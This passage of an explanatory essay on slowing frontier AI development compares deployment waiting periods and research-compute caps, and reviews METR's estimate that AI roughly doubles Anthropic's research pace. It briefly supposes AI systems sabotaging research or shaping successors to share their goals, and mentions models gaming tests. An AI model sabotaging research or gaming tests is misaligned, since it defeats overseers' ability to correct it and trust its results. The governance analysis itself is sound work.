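So the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI speeds up research before the milestone being delayed. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay from a 14-day wait would imply that AI speeds up research about 14-fold between now and superintelligence. Lifland's two-week delay to full automation of AI research would imply a nearly threefold speed-up by then.

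The formula overstates the effect of longer waits. With a 14-fold speed-up, it gives 158 days for a 60-day wait, while Gould and Bostock found 126. The rule slows progress, so the model in use falls less far behind than the formula implies. Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest result to research continuing with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the newest. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two before critical capabilities arrive, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

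Waiting periods should cause little catch-up when they end. Developers could immediately start using the delayed model, but they would still have to do the research they missed while using weaker ones. Catch-up should be small partly because the rule lets training continue. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers also blocking the next round of training but decides against it, because that would build up an overhang of algorithms and discourage developers from submitting models for testing. In her version, the waiting period starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. It would initially last ten days and might later rise to 90.

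### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example currently uses 64 percent of its compute for this research, so the cap would reduce that compute by a factor of about 4.3.

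The definition covers any work that improves capabilities, including experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with these. It also covers customer traffic if the company trains on it. A company that postponed a large run therefore could not simply move the chips to other capability research, as it could under a halt on pretraining alone. Each company would log all its computing jobs and classify them with a mixture of AI and human review. An independent auditor would check the published totals.

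Gan's model gives a somewhat smaller effect. A cap that began at the start of the 18-month takeoff would delay the takeoff's end by about nine months. The delay could not exceed 12.6 months, however long the takeoff lasted, because compute doubles every six months and the company's research compute would be back at its starting level by then. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage.

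Under Gan's square-root relation, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research about threefold. The effect could plausibly be larger, because the earlier estimate for the same cut was a sixfold slowdown, although that estimate leaves out growth in chips. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough. They would use the year to put in place a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

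### Caps and waits slow different stretches

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project compares limits on research compute with a much longer wait, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The compute limits would add most of their delay while AI capabilities are still fairly low. The wait would allow faster progress at first but slow it more later.

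This fits both calculations above. In Gan's model, the delay from a cap keeps growing, but more slowly as compute accumulates. A wait delays progress the most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which the group expects late in the takeoff. The group prefers to gain time then because haste is riskier and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

The group sees other advantages in waits. They delay when AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals. The public would also probably get new models before AI companies used them for research. But auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

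Enforcing a compute limit requires judging which work is safety research, since a company could describe capability work that way. The group proposes allotting 70 percent of compute to serving customers, 25 percent to safety research and 5 percent to capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety allocation, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capability work there would pay for the computing and share the benefits with its competitors.

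### How much AI already speeds up research

All these estimates depend on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal results for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing. The team also used employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people.

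METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further.

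The estimate covers only one company, and it is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

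In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. This speed-up applies to overall progress, which is a stronger claim than saying that employees are 1.7 times as productive, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

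The result surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. The group now expects full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, but it has not settled on why its model was wrong. The delay estimates come from the same line of modelling, so their errors could be much larger than the differences between them.

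Anthropic has also shared a graph of how automated its research and development tasks have become over time, and Lifland and colleagues find that extending it gives full automation of AI research in late 2027. But more automation or more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that research need not speed up as much as coding does, though others at METR dispute his analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double the pace of research. Researchers may also use the extra code to test ideas that nobody would have bothered with before.

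### If the feedback is weak

Waiting periods lose most of their effect if AI helps research only a little. By the formula above, a 60-day wait delays a milestone by about 42 days if AI doubles the pace of research along the way, and by 11 days if the pace rises by 20 percent. In a model like that of Whitfill and colleagues, where progress depends on compute and AI researchers play no part, the wait would change nothing. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to cause little delay and so have less reason to oppose it.

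A one-off training delay is different because developers take longer to make up the missed training if methods improve more slowly, even though weak feedback means they lose less by doing without a new model. Suppose a developer again stops all training for six weeks, but software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year instead of tenfold. In the flow model, the developer is 22 days behind six months after resuming and 11 days behind after a year. The estimate of two to three days for Anthropic's narrower delay may therefore be too low if the group has overestimated the speed of software progress.

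ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changes the AI Futures Project's model to allow for weaker feedback. His version separates two kinds of research judgment. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large run, which AI can learn from repeated tests. The other is recognising whether a better score reflects something of real value. Feedback on that is slow and unreliable, because models can game the tests and the answer often depends on how people use them.

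In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first kind of judgment but lowers it to half a standard deviation for the second. With no deliberate slowdown, AI that surpasses top experts at nearly all tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds improve at the faster rate. The slower rate is an assumption, but it illustrates how one hard-to-automate skill could add 20 months.

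A compute cap would cause a longer delay for a milestone that was due later. By Gan's formula, a cap that cut research compute 4.3-fold from January 2027 would delay a milestone due that June by about four months, and one due in February 2029 by about ten. The cap reduces experiments and training whether people or AI systems direct them, so its effect doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement. A cap is therefore the safer choice for a government that only wants to gain time and is unsure how strongly AI speeds up its own development, though much of that time would come while AI systems are still relatively weak.
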